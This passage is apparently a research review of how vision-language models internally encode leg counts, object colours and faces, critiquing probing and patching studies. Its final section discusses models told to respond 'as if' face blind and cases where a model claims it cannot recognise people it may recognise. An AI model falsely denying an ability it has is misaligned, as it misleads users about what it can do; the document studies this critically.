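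Zhou and colleagues looked at the errors in which the VLM gave the familiar count. The probe gave the true count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer in 49.8% of these errors for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 62.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version. In later layers, the probe favored the familiar count instead. They included only layers where the probe was more than 90% accurate on photographs it had not been trained on.

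Traces of editing can't easily explain this result, because the probes were never trained on edited images of animals. They were also trained only on cases the VLM answered correctly, so they may have learned to predict the number the VLM was about to give. In that case, a reading of "five" would suggest that the VLM was on course to give the right answer at that layer.

But the true count needed to pass 50% at only one layer, so a probe that sometimes confuses four with five could produce a match by mistake at any of several layers. The probes' accuracy on ordinary photographs may also overstate their accuracy on edited pictures. It would help to know how often the probes favour "five" at some layer when the animal has four legs. In half of the smaller model's errors, and more than a third of the larger model's, the true count did not pass 50% at any layer.

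To measure how much the edit affected the output, Zhou and colleagues compared 197 pairs of original and edited images. The 3-billion-parameter model answered correctly for 138 of the originals and 6 of the edited versions. For each image, they calculated the margin between the two counts:

t = logit(true count) − logit(familiar count)

Here "true" refers to the edited image in both cases. For a dog with an added leg, t is the logit for "5" minus the logit for "4", whether the model is looking at the original or the edited picture. The effect of the edit is then

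M = t(edited) − t(original)

They then used activation patching: while the model processed an original image, they replaced its final-position activation at one layer with the activation from the edited image. Patching barely changed the margin through the middle layers. Patching just before layer 27 of 36 raised the margin by 0.067, and patching just after that layer's attention step raised it by 0.227. Patching after the last layer raised it by 0.301.

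Replacing the activation after the last layer reproduces the model's output for the edited image, so 0.301 is the average of M, the whole effect of the edit. It multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by e^0.301, or about 1.35. The extra leg therefore influences the answer, but far too little to change it. If "four" was 100 times as likely as "five" for a normal dog, an edit with this effect would leave it about 74 times as likely.

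About half of that effect came from the attention step of layer 27, so the difference between the images probably reached the final position largely there. The weak effect of patching earlier layers is harder to interpret, because later layers could still draw on the original picture at the image positions, which could have diluted what the patch introduced.

Zhou and colleagues also found that, across the pairs, the change in the probe's reading predicted the change in the output much better in the last third of the network than in the middle third. This is partly expected, because activations near the end have few layers left to change them. Two other models showed the same pattern, but Zhou and colleagues did the patching only on the smaller Qwen model.

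### Separating the true count from the answer

El-Shangiti and colleagues trained separate probes on the same final-position activations, one to predict the true count and another to predict the VLM's answer. They needed both because a probe for the true count alone can't show how the VLM represents the wrong answer it then gives. They tested four open VLMs on images of one to nine coloured shapes on a white background.

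Most types of probe recovered the true count with F1 scores above 80%. (F1 combines the share of a probe's predictions that are right with the share of cases it finds.) The probes for the true count peaked in earlier layers than the probes for the answer, which usually peaked near the final layer.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then measured whether the two probes relied on the same directions in activation space:

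alignment = (ρ₁ + … + ρₖ) / k

Each ρ is the cosine of the angle between a main direction used by one probe and the best-matching direction used by the other. A score of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular. Alignment was limited for logistic regression, and the scores were close to 0 for the non-linear probes. El-Shangiti and colleagues infer that the VLMs encode the correct count but connect it only weakly to their answers. However, flexible classifiers can make the same predictions with very different weights. Comparing two probes trained on the same target would show how much of the misalignment comes from the probes themselves.

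They also tested whether the direction for the true count could change the answer, using InternVL2-1B, which counted only about a quarter of the images correctly. They added a vector pointing from the model's wrong count towards the right one:

h′ = h + α·r·d, where d = (w_true − w_answer) / ‖w_true − w_answer‖

The vectors w_true and w_answer are the probe's weights for the two numbers, r is the typical size of the activation's coordinates, and α sets the strength. On images with mixed colours and shapes, accuracy rose from about 27% to 46% at the best strength. Random directions of the same length did not help.

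This is good evidence that the direction can influence the model's answer, but weaker evidence that the model had encoded the right number, because the researchers supplied that number when they chose the direction. If pushing towards "seven" makes the model say "seven", the method will raise accuracy whenever seven is correct, whether or not the model had encoded it. A better control would push towards wrong numbers and check whether the model gives those just as often.

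El-Shangiti and colleagues also used an error probe, this time on the language model's activations, to decide when to challenge an answer. If the probe predicted a mistake, they told the model that its answer was definitely wrong and had it try again. This raised InternVL2-4B's accuracy on the mixed images from 34.62% to 50.21%, though challenging every answer did about as well. The correct count may have become available on the second attempt, but a model told that "six" is wrong can also reach the right answer by trying a neighbouring number.

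### An uneven comparison

Vo and colleagues' probe was trained on thousands of labelled pictures of four-legged and five-legged animals, and it only had to choose between those two options. The VLM had to answer an open question about a kind of animal that was probably very rare in its training data. "Four" is correct for almost every ordinary picture of a dog, so a model gains very little in training from learning to count a dog's legs. The gap between 95.26% and 49.71% may therefore reflect the probe's training on the task rather than the language model receiving a correct count and overriding it.

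Other tests by Vo and colleagues are relevant to this objection. When they gave GPT-4.1 two labelled examples, one with four legs and one with five, its accuracy on the animals rose from 9.52% to 25.27%. Calling the labels "verified" and adding a hint that the animal had an unusual number of legs raised it to 60.81%. So part of the original failure may have come from the model not expecting such pictures. However, a model that has just seen a five-legged example and been told to expect something unusual could guess "five" without counting.

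The same examples and hint had a different effect on o4-mini. It gave the familiar count only 13.04% of the time, down from 97.25%, but its accuracy reached only 8.30%. Nearly four-fifths of its answers were some other wrong number. If the correct count had been available and only the prior had kept the model from giving it, weakening the prior should have raised accuracy much more.

Models trained to mark objects with coordinates provide better evidence that a VLM can count unusual legs. Moondream-2B, which marks each leg and counts the marks, was right about 74.36% of the edited animals. Molmo-72B scored 48.90% overall and 90.11% when it used pointing. This supports the objection, since suitable training closes much of the gap. But these models differ from LLaVA-OneVision in more than pointing training, so we can't tell from their scores how much of its failure the same training would remove.

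Vo and colleagues also examined attention in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. In one example, the model attended to all five rings of an altered Audi logo and still answered "four". This makes it unlikely that the error came from attending to the wrong part of the image. However, attention weights show only which positions the model drew on, not whether it extracted a count from them.

Zhou and colleagues' probes address part of the objection, because they learned to count from ordinary photographs rather than edited animals. But training on about 20,000 labelled examples still gave the probes for the 3-billion-parameter model an advantage. The researchers also fine-tuned that model on pairs of images from the benchmark, which raised its accuracy from 11.6% to 65.2%. They describe no separate set of test images for this experiment, so the model may have memorised some of the answers.

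It would be fairer to fine-tune LLaVA-OneVision on the probe's 5,598 training pictures before comparing the two on the same 696 test pictures. If the model then matched the probe, that would suggest it had originally made errors because it hadn't been trained to use what the encoder registered. If it still answered "four", there would be a stronger case that something in the language model was blocking the information. Neither result would show that the count was available to the language model when it gave its original answer, let alone that the model withheld it.

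## The blue banana: following the image's answer through the layers

An object's colour is usually easier to judge than the number of legs in a picture, so if a VLM calls a blue banana yellow, it is harder to blame a small detail or a difficult task. In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) tested ten VLMs on such pictures. They concluded that the models encode the blue about equally well whether or not they report it, and that errors arise in "arbitration", where the model chooses between the image and the language prior. The researchers did not train the models to conceal colours, and "yellow" is a mistaken report rather than a denial.

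The pictures come from a dataset that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Pixels Versus Priors*. They chose objects with a well-known colour, found a photograph of each on a white background, and changed the object's hue while keeping its texture and shading. They picked the new colour from those that a VLM rated least likely for the object. For size conflicts, they paired objects whose real sizes differ at least tenfold and reversed the difference, so that a fly appears bigger than a strawberry.

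Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used 493 recoloured objects and 727 size conflicts. The size results are less reliable because agreement fell to between 48% and 54% when the question asked which object was smaller instead of which was bigger. The researchers suspect the models were reacting to keywords, so they focused their main experiments on colour.

### Where "blue" overtakes "yellow"

At every layer, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues applied the logit lens to the final position and compared the word that matches the image with the word that matches the prior. To allow for different spellings, they took the highest logit among six forms of each word: "blue", "Blue", "BLUE", two forms that begin with a space, and pieces of the colour's hexadecimal code, the notation used on web pages. For a blue banana, the two scores at layer ℓ are

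v(ℓ) = max W_t·LN(h_ℓ), over the six forms t of "blue"

y(ℓ) = max W_t·LN(h_ℓ), over the six forms t of "yellow"

where W_t is the output layer's row for token t. The crossover layer is the first at which v is greater than y and remains so at the next layer. Suppose the scores for "blue" and "yellow" are 5.1 and 5.6 at layer 14, 6.0 and 5.8 at layer 15, and 6.7 and 5.9 at layer 16. The crossover is then at layer 15. If "yellow" had regained the lead at layer 16, layer 15 would not have counted. The definition also mentions "transition constraints", which the paper does not specify.

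The average crossover came 36% of the way through DeepSeek-Janus-Pro and 71% of the way through Qwen2-VL. An early crossover did not make a model more reliable. LLaVA-OneVision crossed over at 60% of its depth and InternVL2 at 66%, but the image's word finished ahead for 96% of the pictures in LLaVA-OneVision and only 58% in InternVL2.

In larger versions of InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL, the crossover came earlier and the image's word won more often. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues present this as a general effect of scale, but in the larger version of LLaVA-v1.5 the crossover came later, at 52% of the depth instead of 42%, and the image's word won 91% of the time at both sizes. *Bigger Is Not Better*, which covers six model families, reports the opposite, that larger models rely more on language priors.

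### Comparing successes with failures

To measure how strongly a model encoded the change of colour, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran it on the recoloured picture and on the ordinary one, then calculated the distance between the two activations:

D = ‖h_blue − h_yellow‖

They did this three-quarters of the way to the crossover. They then compared the average distance for successes, where the image's word was ahead of the prior's word at the last layer, with the average for failures, where the prior's word was ahead. A ratio of 1 means the averages were equal. The table also gives the results of the patching experiment described below.

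| Model | Failures out of 493 | Distance ratio, successes to failures | p-value | Outputs flipped by patching every position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Janus-Pro | 59 | 1.01 | 0.946 | 82% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 136 | 1.02 | 0.559 | 60% |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 33 | 1.20 | 0.002 | 78% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 22 | 1.00 | 0.916 | 68% |
| Qwen2-VL | 137 | 1.02 | 0.347 | 82% |
| BLIP-2 | 32 | 1.09 | 0.093 | not tested |
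| InternVL2 | 212 | 0.96 | 0.049 | 63% |
| InternVL2-26B | 82 | 0.99 | 0.776 | 72% |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 56 | 0.81 | 0.017 | 73% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 39 | 0.96 | 0.042 | 84% |

Linear probes gave similar results. About a tenth of the way through the layers of the seven smaller models, the probes' AUC ranged from 0.865 to 1.000. Their average confidence differed by no more than 0.022 between successes and failures.

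Nooralahzadeh and colleagues then looked for what did predict success. Across the seven smaller models, the share of successes had a rank correlation of ρ = 0.847 with the logit gap, which is the lead of the image's word over the prior's at the last layer. Its rank correlation with the distance between activations was only 0.198. They infer that success depends on how the model uses the colour rather than on how strongly it encodes it.

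The first correlation is close to true by definition, so it explains little about why "blue" loses. A picture counts as a success when the logit gap is above zero, so a model with a large average gap nearly always succeeds on many pictures. For example, a model with gaps of 4, 3, 5 and −1 on four pictures has an average gap of 2.75 and succeeds on 75% of them, while a model with gaps of 1, −1, 0.5 and −0.5 has an average gap of 0 and succeeds on half.

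The weak correlation for distance is also hard to interpret. With only seven models, a value of 0.198 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.65 to 0.83. The distances averaged 178.60 in DeepSeek-Janus-Pro and 3.80 in LLaVA-NeXT, a difference that may reflect the scale of each network's activations more than how well it encodes colour. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tested whether distance predicted success on individual pictures and got an AUC of 0.528, almost chance. But they pooled all seven models, and differences in scale between models could hide a relationship within any one of them.

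### Which pictures count as failures

Comparing successes with failures avoids the problem of scale because it stays within one model. However, it sorts the pictures by two logits at the last layer, which don't always match the answer the model gives. By this measure, InternVL2 followed the image on 58% of the pictures. In a later experiment on 293 of the same pictures, its accuracy was 83.6% before any intervention. If that accuracy is typical, InternVL2 made about 80 errors on the full set, and it answered more than half of its 212 "failures" correctly.

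A likely reason is that the model was about to write another word. In InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT, the image's word ranked between 69th and 559th among the possible next tokens. A model that begins its answer with "The banana is" has not yet reached the colour, so whether "blue" or "yellow" ranks higher at that point may not predict which it will write. For these two models, similar encoding in the two groups is weak evidence that blue was encoded when the model actually answered "yellow".

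Other models have too few failures for a precise comparison. The statistical test in effect measures how often a randomly chosen success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen failure. LLaVA-OneVision had 471 successes and 22 failures, so this share would have to exceed about 62% to be significant. If the true share were 60%, the test would fail to detect the difference more than half the time. A p-value of 0.916 means that the test found no evidence of a difference, but it doesn't show that the groups were equal.

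Four of the ten models showed a significant difference. In three of them, the distance was larger for failures, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues point out. In LLaVA-v1.5, it was 20% larger for successes, as we'd expect if weak encoding caused some of the errors. This result (p = 0.002) is the only one of the four that would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold by the number of tests. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model, the distance was larger for failures, so weak encoding may not explain errors across the family, but the results do not rule it out for LLaVA-v1.5.

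### Whether the readouts detect "blue"

Even if the distances were equal, they would show only that the model processed the two pictures differently, not that it represented the colour blue. Suppose the ordinary banana gives an activation of (0, 0) and the recoloured one gives (3, 4), a distance of 5. An activation of (5, 0) is equally far away but in another direction, which might stand for "green", "unripe" or "odd-looking".

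A probe could settle this if it had learned to tell blue objects from red or green ones. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues write that their probes classify "the visual attribute", but never state what the classes were. If the probes separated recoloured pictures from ordinary ones, they could have succeeded by detecting an unnatural hue, much as the leg-counting probes could have detected traces of editing. The researchers acknowledge that probes trained on specific attribute labels would be a more targeted test, which suggests they did not train theirs to name colours.

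The probes' confidence is also less informative than it seems. In LLaVA-NeXT, it averaged 0.517 for successes and 0.521 for failures. Both averages are close to a half, so the probe was about equally unsure in each group.

A better test would train a probe to classify the colour of cars, cups and other objects, then apply it to the bananas that the model called yellow. If the probe classified those bananas as blue, neither a general sign of editing nor a peculiarity of bananas could easily explain the result.

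### Replacing the activations

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the encoded colour affects the answer. They tested nine of the models, each on 100 pairs of pictures. While a model processed the blue banana, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from the ordinary yellow banana. They chose a layer close to the average crossover, such as layer 12 for LLaVA-v1.5, whose average was 13.5.

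When they replaced the activations at every position, 60% to 84% of outputs changed from the image's colour to the usual one. Among pictures where the model had originally followed the image, the figure was 79% to 94%. When they replaced only the final position, it was 0% to 1%. They conclude that the layer has a causal role in the answer and that patching only the last position, a common method for text-only models, does not work for VLMs.

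But replacing every position is nearly the same as showing the model the other picture. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) explains why in its definition of patching, where each layer's output is the next layer's input and the computation continues from the replaced values. If all positions hold the activations from the yellow banana and the question is the same, every later layer computes exactly what it would have for that picture, so the first word of the answer must be the same too. Later words could differ, because they may still draw on what earlier layers stored about the blue banana.

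The same would happen at any layer, so the result doesn't show that the crossover layer is special. An answer of "yellow" after the patch doesn't show that the prior overrode the image either, since the model's activations now encode yellow. Some outputs didn't flip, but this would happen even after a complete swap, since Golovanevsky and colleagues found that three VLMs named the expected colour for only 82% to 87% of the ordinary pictures.

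Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that none of the 900 patched outputs changed from the usual colour to the image's colour. They take this as evidence that the effect runs in one direction. However, the replacement activations all came from ordinary pictures, so there was no blue to transfer. Copying activations from the blue banana into a run on the yellow one would test the other direction.

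Patching only the image positions is more informative, because the words of the question keep their activations from the blue banana. This flipped between 51% and 84% of outputs, while patching only the text positions flipped at most 2%, so the models were still taking the colour from the image positions at this depth. In Qwen2-VL, patching only the image positions flipped 57% of outputs and patching everything flipped 82%, so some of the colour information had probably already moved to the text positions.

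This is good evidence that the encoded colour is available when the model gives the right answer. It provides almost no evidence about errors, because a flip could occur only on a picture where the model had first answered with the image's colour.

Whether last-position patching fails depends on the layer. As with Zhou and colleagues' leg counts, a patch halfway through the network may do little because later layers can still use the original picture. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports the same pattern in a language model told to avoid a certain word. Patching one position had no effect up to layer 17 but changed the word's probability by as much as 0.38 in the last layers.

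In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) patched the final position on pictures from the same dataset and got large effects. They showed five models a recoloured strawberry and asked either what colour the strawberry is "here" or what colour a strawberry "usually" is. Copying the final-position activation from the "here" run into the "usually" run changed at least half of the answers by layer 12 in LLaVA-NeXT and layer 18 in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. When they kept the question fixed and swapped the pictures, patching the final position also shifted the output, mainly in the second half of the network.

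### How often the prior wins

Lietzow and colleagues, some of whom helped to build the dataset, describe a model calling a blue banana yellow as the less common kind of conflict. When they asked models directly about the colour in the picture, recolouring the object lowered accuracy by at most 7.3 percentage points. Golovanevsky and colleagues found a drop of 0.4 to 4.2 points in three other models, and the remaining errors were typically confusions between close hues, such as "gold" for an orange object, rather than reversions to the object's usual colour.

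The five models in Lietzow and colleagues' study had more trouble in the opposite direction. When shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour strawberries usually are, they were right only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often gave the colour in the picture.

To find out how the models manage to give the usual colour, Lietzow and colleagues looked for the attention heads responsible. Each attention step consists of many heads that work separately. They identified 2.5% to 4.8% of the heads in each model and set those heads' outputs at the final position to zero. This changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour to the colour shown. It changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of the answers about the picture itself.

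Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report the visible colour by default and need a specific mechanism to answer from memory. This makes it less plausible that models answer yellow because memory normally outweighs the image. But they analysed only pictures for which a model had answered both questions as expected, between 73 and 212 out of 467, so they left out cases where a model called a blue banana yellow when asked about the picture. Switching off the same heads in those cases would show whether the memory mechanism had become active at the wrong time.

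In their patching experiments, information from the image took effect at an earlier layer than information from memory. Using the logit lens, Golovanevsky and colleagues saw the reverse: when they asked what colour most strawberries are, the usual colour rose first and the visible one overtook it near the end. Both results make sense if the activations encode the visible colour before the output layer can read it. The crossover may then mark where "blue" becomes readable rather than where it overrides "yellow".

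Prior-driven errors may be more common with other kinds of pictures, as they were with five-legged animals. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports such errors in five domains and finds that giving VLMs crops, zoomed views or outlines of the relevant object does not reliably prevent them.

### Recovering the colour from a failed picture

If the blue was encoded but unused, a small change to the model or the question might bring it out. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried this with *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations. They computed the vector from 200 objects:

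d = mean(h_recoloured) − mean(h_ordinary)

They then added a multiple of d at every position while the model answered questions about the other 293 pictures. In a second version, they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents an activation as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They strengthened the 50 features most associated with recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 most associated with ordinary ones.

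The gains were small. The largest was for InternVL2, where the second method raised accuracy from 83.6% to 87.4% by correcting 14 answers and spoiling 3. The other two models gained between 1.4 and 3.4 percentage points. These figures are for the best of five layers, and the researchers also tried several strengths. They do not describe a separate set of pictures for choosing the layer and strength, so some of the gain may be luck. They also report no test on ordinary pictures, where a push towards unusual colours could cause new errors.

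Still, the corrected answers are better evidence than a similar gain from steering a count towards the right number, because here the researchers did not supply the answer. The vector is an average over objects recoloured in many different ways, so it can't work just by pushing the model towards "blue". If a model then names the right colour, the information probably came from its own activations, although some colours may have been frequent enough among the 200 objects to bias the vector towards them. InternVL2 made about 48 errors on these pictures, so the method recovered the colour in roughly three out of ten of those cases.

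Steering worked best in early layers. In InternVL2, adding the vector at layer 3 raised accuracy by 3.4 points, but adding it near the crossover had almost no effect. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues suggest that an intervention has to come before arbitration begins. Alternatively, the vector may have strengthened an early signal that was too weak in some of the failures. That would fit poorly with their claim that encoding strength doesn't matter.

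Rewording the question also suggests that some of the missed colours were usable. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues asked about 100 pictures in eight ways, such as "What color is this banana?" and "Identify the color of the banana." Three models favoured the same colour under all eight wordings for an average of 81.7% of the pictures. For the rest, they favoured the image's colour under some wordings and the usual colour under others. If a model processes the image before the question, the information that led it to favour "blue" under one wording must also have been present when it favoured "yellow" under another.

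This comparison has the same weakness as the rest of the crossover analysis, since it relies on two logits rather than written answers. Repeating it with written answers would give pairs of runs in which a model names the colour of a banana correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. Patching the activations at the final position from the correct run into the incorrect one, layer by layer, could then show where the blue stopped influencing the answer.

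## Faces: a model told to respond as if it cannot recognise anyone

A developer may want a model to claim less ability to recognise faces than it has. The developer can guide the model with a system prompt, which is text placed before a conversation. In August 2024, the AI company Anthropic published the system prompts for its assistant Claude. The one for Claude 3.5 Sonnet included the sentence "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind".

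The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, quotes more of the rule. It barred Claude from naming people or implying that it recognised them. If the user said who was in the picture, Claude could discuss that person but not confirm the match. Claude had to reply as if it could not recognise people from images.

The words "as if" leave open whether Claude could recognise faces. These prompts don't apply when programmers use the models through the API, and Willison wondered whether the models might be better at recognising faces there than he had thought. But Anthropic would also have had a reason to write this rule for a model that was bad at recognising faces, which might give a stranger the wrong name.

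### "I won't" and "I can't"

Suppose a user uploads a portrait of Barack Obama and asks who it is. If the model replies "I don't identify people from their faces", it refuses without saying whether it recognised him. If it instead replies "I don't recognise this person", it also withholds the name, but when the name was available to it, the reply is false and misleads the user about what the model can do. Anthropic's 2024 rule called for replies that at least implied that the model didn't recognise the person.

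"I can't identify people in images" is ambiguous, because "can't" may mean that the model isn't allowed to or that it isn't able to. Developers' documentation mixes the two meanings. Anthropic wrote in a version of its image input guide, with sample code for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that Claude "cannot be used to identify" people and would refuse to do so. Amazon writes in AWS's *Image understanding limitations* that its Nova models lack the capability to identify people and will refuse to do so.

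A model can also decline a request while openly acknowledging that it recognises the subject. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, quotes an example from the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. A user asks for a banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and the model's reply begins "That's Sonic, so I can't put him on the banner". The "can't" refers to a copyright rule.

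Training data can blur the distinction too. *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset* (2024), a study of how to make VLMs forget faces, includes both "I am unable to" and "I'm not authorized to" among its sample refusals. Training on such a mixture does not teach a model to use the phrase that fits its actual state.

The same problem affects measurements of refusal. The grading instructions in *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark for VLMs, count an answer as a refusal whether the model says it cannot help or cites safety guidelines. A refusal rate measured this way doesn't show how often a model claimed to be unable to recognise someone.

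### An instruction or a trained habit

Models refused to identify people before Claude had its face-blind prompt. OpenAI described such refusals as a privacy safeguard in its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early commercial VLM.

The face-blind rule does not appear in the prompts that Anthropic published for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The refusal instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic's *System Prompts* dates to April 2026, contain no rule about faces either. The Opus prompt mentions an "image_reminder" that Anthropic may add to a user's message, but does not give its text. According to Anthropic's more recent *System prompts*, the company publishes one version of each current model's core prompt and uses others that it doesn't publish, so the absence of a face rule from the published text is only weak evidence that the models were not given one.

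Even if Anthropic has dropped the instruction, training may have left the model with the same habit. In July 2025, Max Woolf, who writes the blog minimaxir, found nothing specifically about privacy in the published prompt for Claude's website, but Claude still didn't name Obama there. He then sent four pictures to six models through their APIs, using his own system prompt to ask for the names of any notable people.

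| Model | Obama | Woolf himself | Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg | Four actors on a film poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Declined | Declined | Declined | Declined |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Described the scene | Described him | Said it could not identify them | Named the film but not the actors |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Correct | Found nobody notable | Correct | Correct |
| Llama 4 Scout | Correct | Found nobody notable | Right names, wrong order | Wrong actors |
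| Mistral Small 3.2 | Correct | Said it could not identify people | One right, one wrong | Wrong actors |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | Correct | Found nobody notable | Correct | Gave the characters' names |

GPT-4.1 and Claude avoided naming anyone even though Woolf had supplied the system prompt himself. He attributes this to training on human feedback, which is plausible, but a separate filter could have the same effect. *MMPB* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether VLMs recognise specific people and things from reference images, lists such filters among the safeguards that companies use. If a filter outside the model removed the name, the model's activations would contain no trace of the refusal.

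*MMPB* also claims that GPT-4V, Claude and Gemini avoid confirming a match even when they recognise it internally. Outside researchers can't check this directly without the models' activations, which the developers don't release. The claim is also too broad, because Gemini readily named people in Woolf's comparison.

After naming Obama, Mistral responded to a portrait of Woolf by apologising that it couldn't identify people in images. Woolf calls this lying about its ability. The general claim was false, but Mistral had probably never learned Woolf's face, so it may not have been withholding a name.

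In a later test, GPT-4.1 and Claude named the public figures in the same pictures, so both had some ability to recognise them. This doesn't show that either model had represented a name internally while it was refusing. To refuse, a model only needs to detect a face and a request to identify it. Its activations could help establish what else it had computed.

### Whether the encoder separates people

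A VLM can recognise a face only if its vision encoder preserves enough detail to distinguish that person from others. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), George, Yeh and colleagues at Persona, an identity-verification company, measured this in encoders not trained for face recognition. They tested CLIP, which many VLMs use; DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from images without captions; and SSCD, which detects copied images. They compared these with two face-recognition models, ArcFace and AdaFace.

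The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Using photographs of 320 people, they fitted a linear probe, a matrix W that maps each image's vector to a smaller one. The score for a pair of images was the cosine similarity of the results:

score = cos(z₁W, z₂W)

They used another 80 people to set a threshold at which the probe would wrongly match about one in 10,000 pairs of different people, then tested the probe on 80 more. No one appeared in more than one group, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising faces. The table gives the percentage of same-person pairs the probe accepted in two photograph collections, CelebA and VGGFace2, after training on one or sixteen images of each person.

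| Encoder | CelebA, 1 image | CelebA, 16 images | VGGFace2, 1 image | VGGFace2, 16 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| DINOv3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 9.6 | 5.6 |
| CLIP | 16.4 | 19.8 | 3.5 | 14.1 |
| SSCD | 6.6 | 9.8 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| ArcFace | 93.7 | 94.0 | 70.7 | 79.6 |
| AdaFace | 93.6 | 94.2 | 31.5 | 66.1 |

George and colleagues conclude that the general-purpose encoders make little identity information accessible. That is reasonable for a company worried about misuse, but the test was very strict. If the threshold worked as intended, a score unrelated to identity would accept only 0.01% of same-person pairs. CLIP accepted up to 19.8%, about 2,000 times as many, so its vectors do encode something about identity. The smaller differences are less reliable, since some rates fell when the probe was trained on more images.

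They also tried to erase this information by removing the directions in which different people's average vectors varied most. They report that this reduced the general-purpose encoders' rates to low single digits, but CLIP's best rate on CelebA fell only from 19.8% to 13.0%. CLIP therefore seems to encode some identity information outside those directions.

Some of what the encoders encode may come from the background rather than the face. When the researchers gradually revealed more of the background, the vectors for two different people in the same setting became more similar than those for one person in two settings. A probe that appears to identify a politician might therefore be detecting a lectern or a flag.

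Telling strangers apart is also different from recognising a celebrity. Many of CLIP's training captions would have named the famous people in the photographs. *MERLOT Reserve* (2022) tested models on matching celebrities' faces to a list of 120 names, and CLIP generally did better than the paper's own model. But CLIP could compare faces with names because it has a text encoder as well as an image encoder. A VLM typically keeps only the image encoder, so its language model has to learn the connection between faces and names again.

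### Connecting a face to a name

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, come closest to testing this connection with faces. They showed VLMs one face and asked which of four others was the same person. The faces were of either celebrities or AI-generated strangers, and all were of East Asian men so that the models couldn't rely on sex or broad ethnic differences. They checked in advance which celebrities each VLM could recognise.

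They also compared the language model's activations at the image positions directly, choosing whichever of the four faces had activations most similar to those of the first. This readout needs no training. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, it was right 92.8% of the time for celebrities and 74.1% for strangers, while the model's direct answers were right 83.9% of the time for celebrities and 65.7% for strangers. The readout figures are for the best layer, so they may be slightly too high.

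Shahgir and colleagues argue that VLMs do better with people they can name because they match the names instead of comparing the faces. But for this model, the advantage for celebrities was already about 19 percentage points in the activations, compared with 18 in the answers. The model may have encoded famous faces better. The pictures could also have contributed, because the researchers used an image generator to produce several views of each person. If the generator had learned the celebrities' faces, it may have kept their likenesses more consistent than the strangers'.

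They used the logit lens to see whether the activations for different faces pointed to different words:

D = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of top-ranked tokens at the image positions of two faces. If one face gives "eye", "nose" and "Lee" and the other gives "eye", "nose" and "Kim", the sets share two of four distinct tokens and D is 0.5. A higher D means the two sets overlap less, but it doesn't show that the tokens are the right names.

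Even when a model can name something in a picture, it may fail to retrieve facts it knows about that thing. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, call this the two-hop problem. When a question mentions the Perito Moreno Glacier by name, early layers of the language model can retrieve facts linked to those words, such as the glacier's location in Argentina. When the question refers to a photograph of the glacier, the model must first identify it. If it does this only in the middle layers, the early layers that usually retrieve the facts have already run.

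One study compared 14 VLMs answering questions about the subject of a picture with the same or a closely related language model answering from the subject's name alone. It included only pictures whose subject the VLM had identified correctly. Eleven of the VLMs did worse from pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, for example, answered 19% of the questions correctly, compared with 30% for its original language model.

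Linear probes supported their explanation. In three LLaVA-type models, probes could identify the pictured object reliably only from the middle or later layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost little or no accuracy when given pictures, probes did well at all layers. The researchers then tested questions that the LLaVA-type models got wrong but their original language models got right. Copying outputs from the language model's early layers into the LLaVA-type model corrected 35% of the wrong answers on average, while copying them to random positions corrected 16%. This suggests that the missed early layers caused some of the errors, though clearly not all.

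Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, EMNLP 2025) found an even larger loss. They tested seven VLMs on everyday objects, foods, landmarks and handwritten digits, using only questions for which the model could identify the object and already knew the answer. Accuracy averaged 84.70% when the question named the object and 42.05% when the model had only the picture.

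The loss may be smaller in newer models. In *GraphSeer* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B correctly named the subjects of 35% and 47% of photographs on two benchmarks, but correctly answered only 6% and 11% of questions about them. Naming the subject in the question raised these scores only to 8% and 14%, so most errors had a cause other than the use of a photograph.

None of these recall studies focused on faces, but they show why a model's extensive knowledge of Obama from text doesn't prove that it can connect that knowledge to his face. They also show that a model's failure to recall a person's job or nationality is poor evidence that it didn't recognise them. A study of withheld names should therefore look for the name itself, and not only in the early layers.

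### Testing whether the name is withheld

No published study appears to have examined the activations of a deployed model while it declined to identify a person from their face. Outsiders could run this experiment on an open model, but only the developers could run it on Claude or GPT.

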